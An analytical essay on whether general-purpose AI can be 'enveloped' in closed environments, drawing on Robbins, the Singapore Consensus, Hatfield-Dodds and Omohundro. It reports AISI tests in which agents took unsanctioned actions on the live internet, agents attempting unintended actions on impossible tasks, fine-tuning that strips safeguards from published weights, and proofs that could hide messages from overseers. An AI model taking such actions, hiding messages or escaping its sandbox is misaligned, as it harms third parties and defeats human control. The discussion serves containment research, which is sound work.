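Designers can enclose a dishwasher because they know its inputs and movements. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, argues that people can accept an AI whose reasoning they can't follow if they know five other things about it. His list works well for a program that checks photographs of moles for signs of cancer, but badly for general-purpose AI.

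| What people must know | Program that classifies moles | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Photographs of moles, with a known range of skin tones | Much of the public web, which is hard to inspect |
| Inputs | One photograph | Whatever users, files and web pages contain |
| Function | To identify malignant moles | Whatever each user asks for |
| Outputs | "Malignant" or "not malignant" | Almost any text, and any action its tools allow |
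| Boundaries | Pictures of moles only | Whatever limits the operator has set, if they work |

Developers know more about the training data than their customers do, but they don't fully control it either. Web datasets are difficult to curate because of their size, as Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) note in *Singapore Consensus*, a set of research priorities discussed by more than 100 conference participants. More disclosure would help with the training data, but it would do little for inputs, functions and outputs, which nobody can list because developers designed the system to handle requests they had not thought of. An operator can therefore do the most about the boundaries, but the 2026 incidents show that an operator can be wrong about them.

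Robbins acknowledges that his requirements would exclude general AI, by which he meant systems that outperform people at nearly everything, but in 2019 he thought such systems were still far off. Today's general-purpose models fail his test for the same reason, because they too are meant to do many different things.

His test may be too strict. He also considered driverless cars unacceptable without a special environment, but Waymo's crash record on ordinary streets is evidence against this. A long safety record can partly make up for not knowing every input. It helps less with general-purpose AI, because developers often replace their models and customers keep finding new uses for them. A million harmless conversations with a model are also weak evidence of how it will behave as an agent with access to a company's network.

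For agents, Robbins's list should also include what the system does when it can't finish its task. A program that classifies moles returns a wrong or uncertain answer, but an agent may try something its operator never intended. Anthropic reports that its pre-release checks did not reveal a problem as severe as the one exposed by the 2026 incidents. It has added tests for this behaviour, including a task with no permitted solution, but says the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release.

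Robbins suggests handling unlimited inputs by making every possible output harmless. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, could receive live video from security cameras all over the world and still produce only a legal move. An operator can similarly restrict a general-purpose model by connecting it to an interface that accepts only a few harmless commands. Robbins evaluates the machine as its user encounters it, so a model and its interface together might pass a test that the model alone would fail.

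### Tools that become agents

Someone then has to keep the interface narrow. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used program for testing software, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a general AI offered only as a tool will not remain a tool. A user can ask it which action would be best and have it write the answer as commands for a robot. A short program then runs the commands, sends the result back to the tool and prompts it for the next action. According to Hatfield-Dodds, this "trivial for-loop" is the only difference between a tool and an agent.

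The argument applies to tools with broad outputs. If someone puts the mole program in a loop, it will only keep classifying moles. The company that serves a model can also refuse to let users run it in a loop, but it loses this control once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Song and colleagues report that users can often undo the protections in a published model with a few dozen steps of further training.

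Hatfield-Dodds also expects restricted tools to lose customers, because conventional software can't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, disagrees. In a comment on Ammann's post, he argues that an AI could solve any problem people have while accepting only formal problem statements and returning solutions with proofs. This is plausible for designing a circuit or a timetable, but a customer who wants a persuasive report or a pleasant kitchen would first have to define "persuasive" or "pleasant" mathematically. Hatfield-Dodds has the better argument about general-purpose products, even if Omohundro is right about a valuable set of technical problems.

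Developers are already connecting AI to open settings. Song and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that can, for example, create files, act on the web or delegate tasks to other agents with little or no supervision, and they say stronger agents are a core focus of developers. Anthropic says that by April 2026 its use of autonomous agents had reached a scale that traditional access controls weren't built for. It is also letting a first group of laboratories and manufacturers try a standard for agents that operate physical devices. These examples are good evidence of the industry's direction, but they don't show what share of agents has web access.

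Open internet access can be dangerous even during a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in 2026, and in 10 of them an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The agents had internet access on purpose, so this was not a failure of isolation. The rate is a poor guide to commercial products because at least the Claude model was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

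Removing web access would have prevented those actions, but it would also remove much of what customers pay for. An offline assistant can still summarise a contract or draft a letter, with the limits on inspection described above, but it can't check whether a train is late, compare today's prices or book a room.

### Uses that could stay closed

The case for closed environments is stronger if the AI doesn't have to be good at everything. Song and colleagues distinguish autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argue that systems with all three are the hardest to control. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly capable in one field but has little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. They think even a future car that drives better than any person would pose a negligible risk of loss of control, because it could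 do little besides drive.

Several uses fit this pattern, and each gives up something different.

| Use | What keeps it closed | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a cooling system or a machine | A short list of commands, and a simple backup that can override the AI | Help with anything outside that job |
| Proving theorems that people have stated | A checker that releases only whether a valid proof exists | The proof itself, which might have taught mathematicians something |
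| Making DNA from an approved list | A machine that rejects every other sequence | Quick access to new sequences |
| Writing software with proofs | A checker that rejects code without a valid proof | Features that nobody can specify exactly |

The second row is stricter than most mathematicians would like. A theorem can have many proofs, so a proof that people read could carry a hidden message even if every step is correct. A laboratory that thinks this is unlikely could release the proofs and get much more from the system.

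The DNA example shows how a narrow interface can also make a proof easier. Hatfield-Dodds objects that nobody could prove a DNA sequence safe for humans, because biologists don't yet know what much of our genetic material does. Omohundro replies that he never proposed such a proof. In his proposal, a biosafety board would approve the sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. The board's review speed then limits how many new sequences can be made. If it can review 20 sequences a week and researchers submit 50, the queue grows by 30 every week.

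Developers could also limit what the AI can do, for instance by removing dangerous knowledge or by training a smaller model for a single field. A system that is bad at finding software flaws is less likely to find one in its sandbox. The more the AI's work depends on the dangerous skill, the more usefulness it loses. A model that predicts protein shapes may never need to understand computer networks, but one that repairs software has to be good at finding flaws.

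AI may also make stronger boundaries affordable. At the seL4 project's rate, verifying ten million lines of code would take about 23,000 person-years. If AI reduced the human work a hundredfold, it would take about 230 person-years, which a large company or a government could pay for.

Ammann argues that verification would favour defenders more than ordinary bug-hunting does, because attackers can use the same AI to look for bugs. When she wrote, AI systems' scores on one test of formal mathematics had risen from 26 to 63 per cent within a year, and the systems have improved a great deal since. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI that writes verified software but denies that it can replace safety work on general-purpose systems, because some tasks will still need machine learning.

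For some tasks, a company could leave the model in its sandbox and use ordinary code instead. Song and colleagues describe research on turning part of what a model has learned into code that people can verify. This works only for skills that the AI can express as a program it can prove correct. They compare the AI to a physicist, who can write a program for steering a rocket but not one that reproduces how the physicist recognises their own mother.
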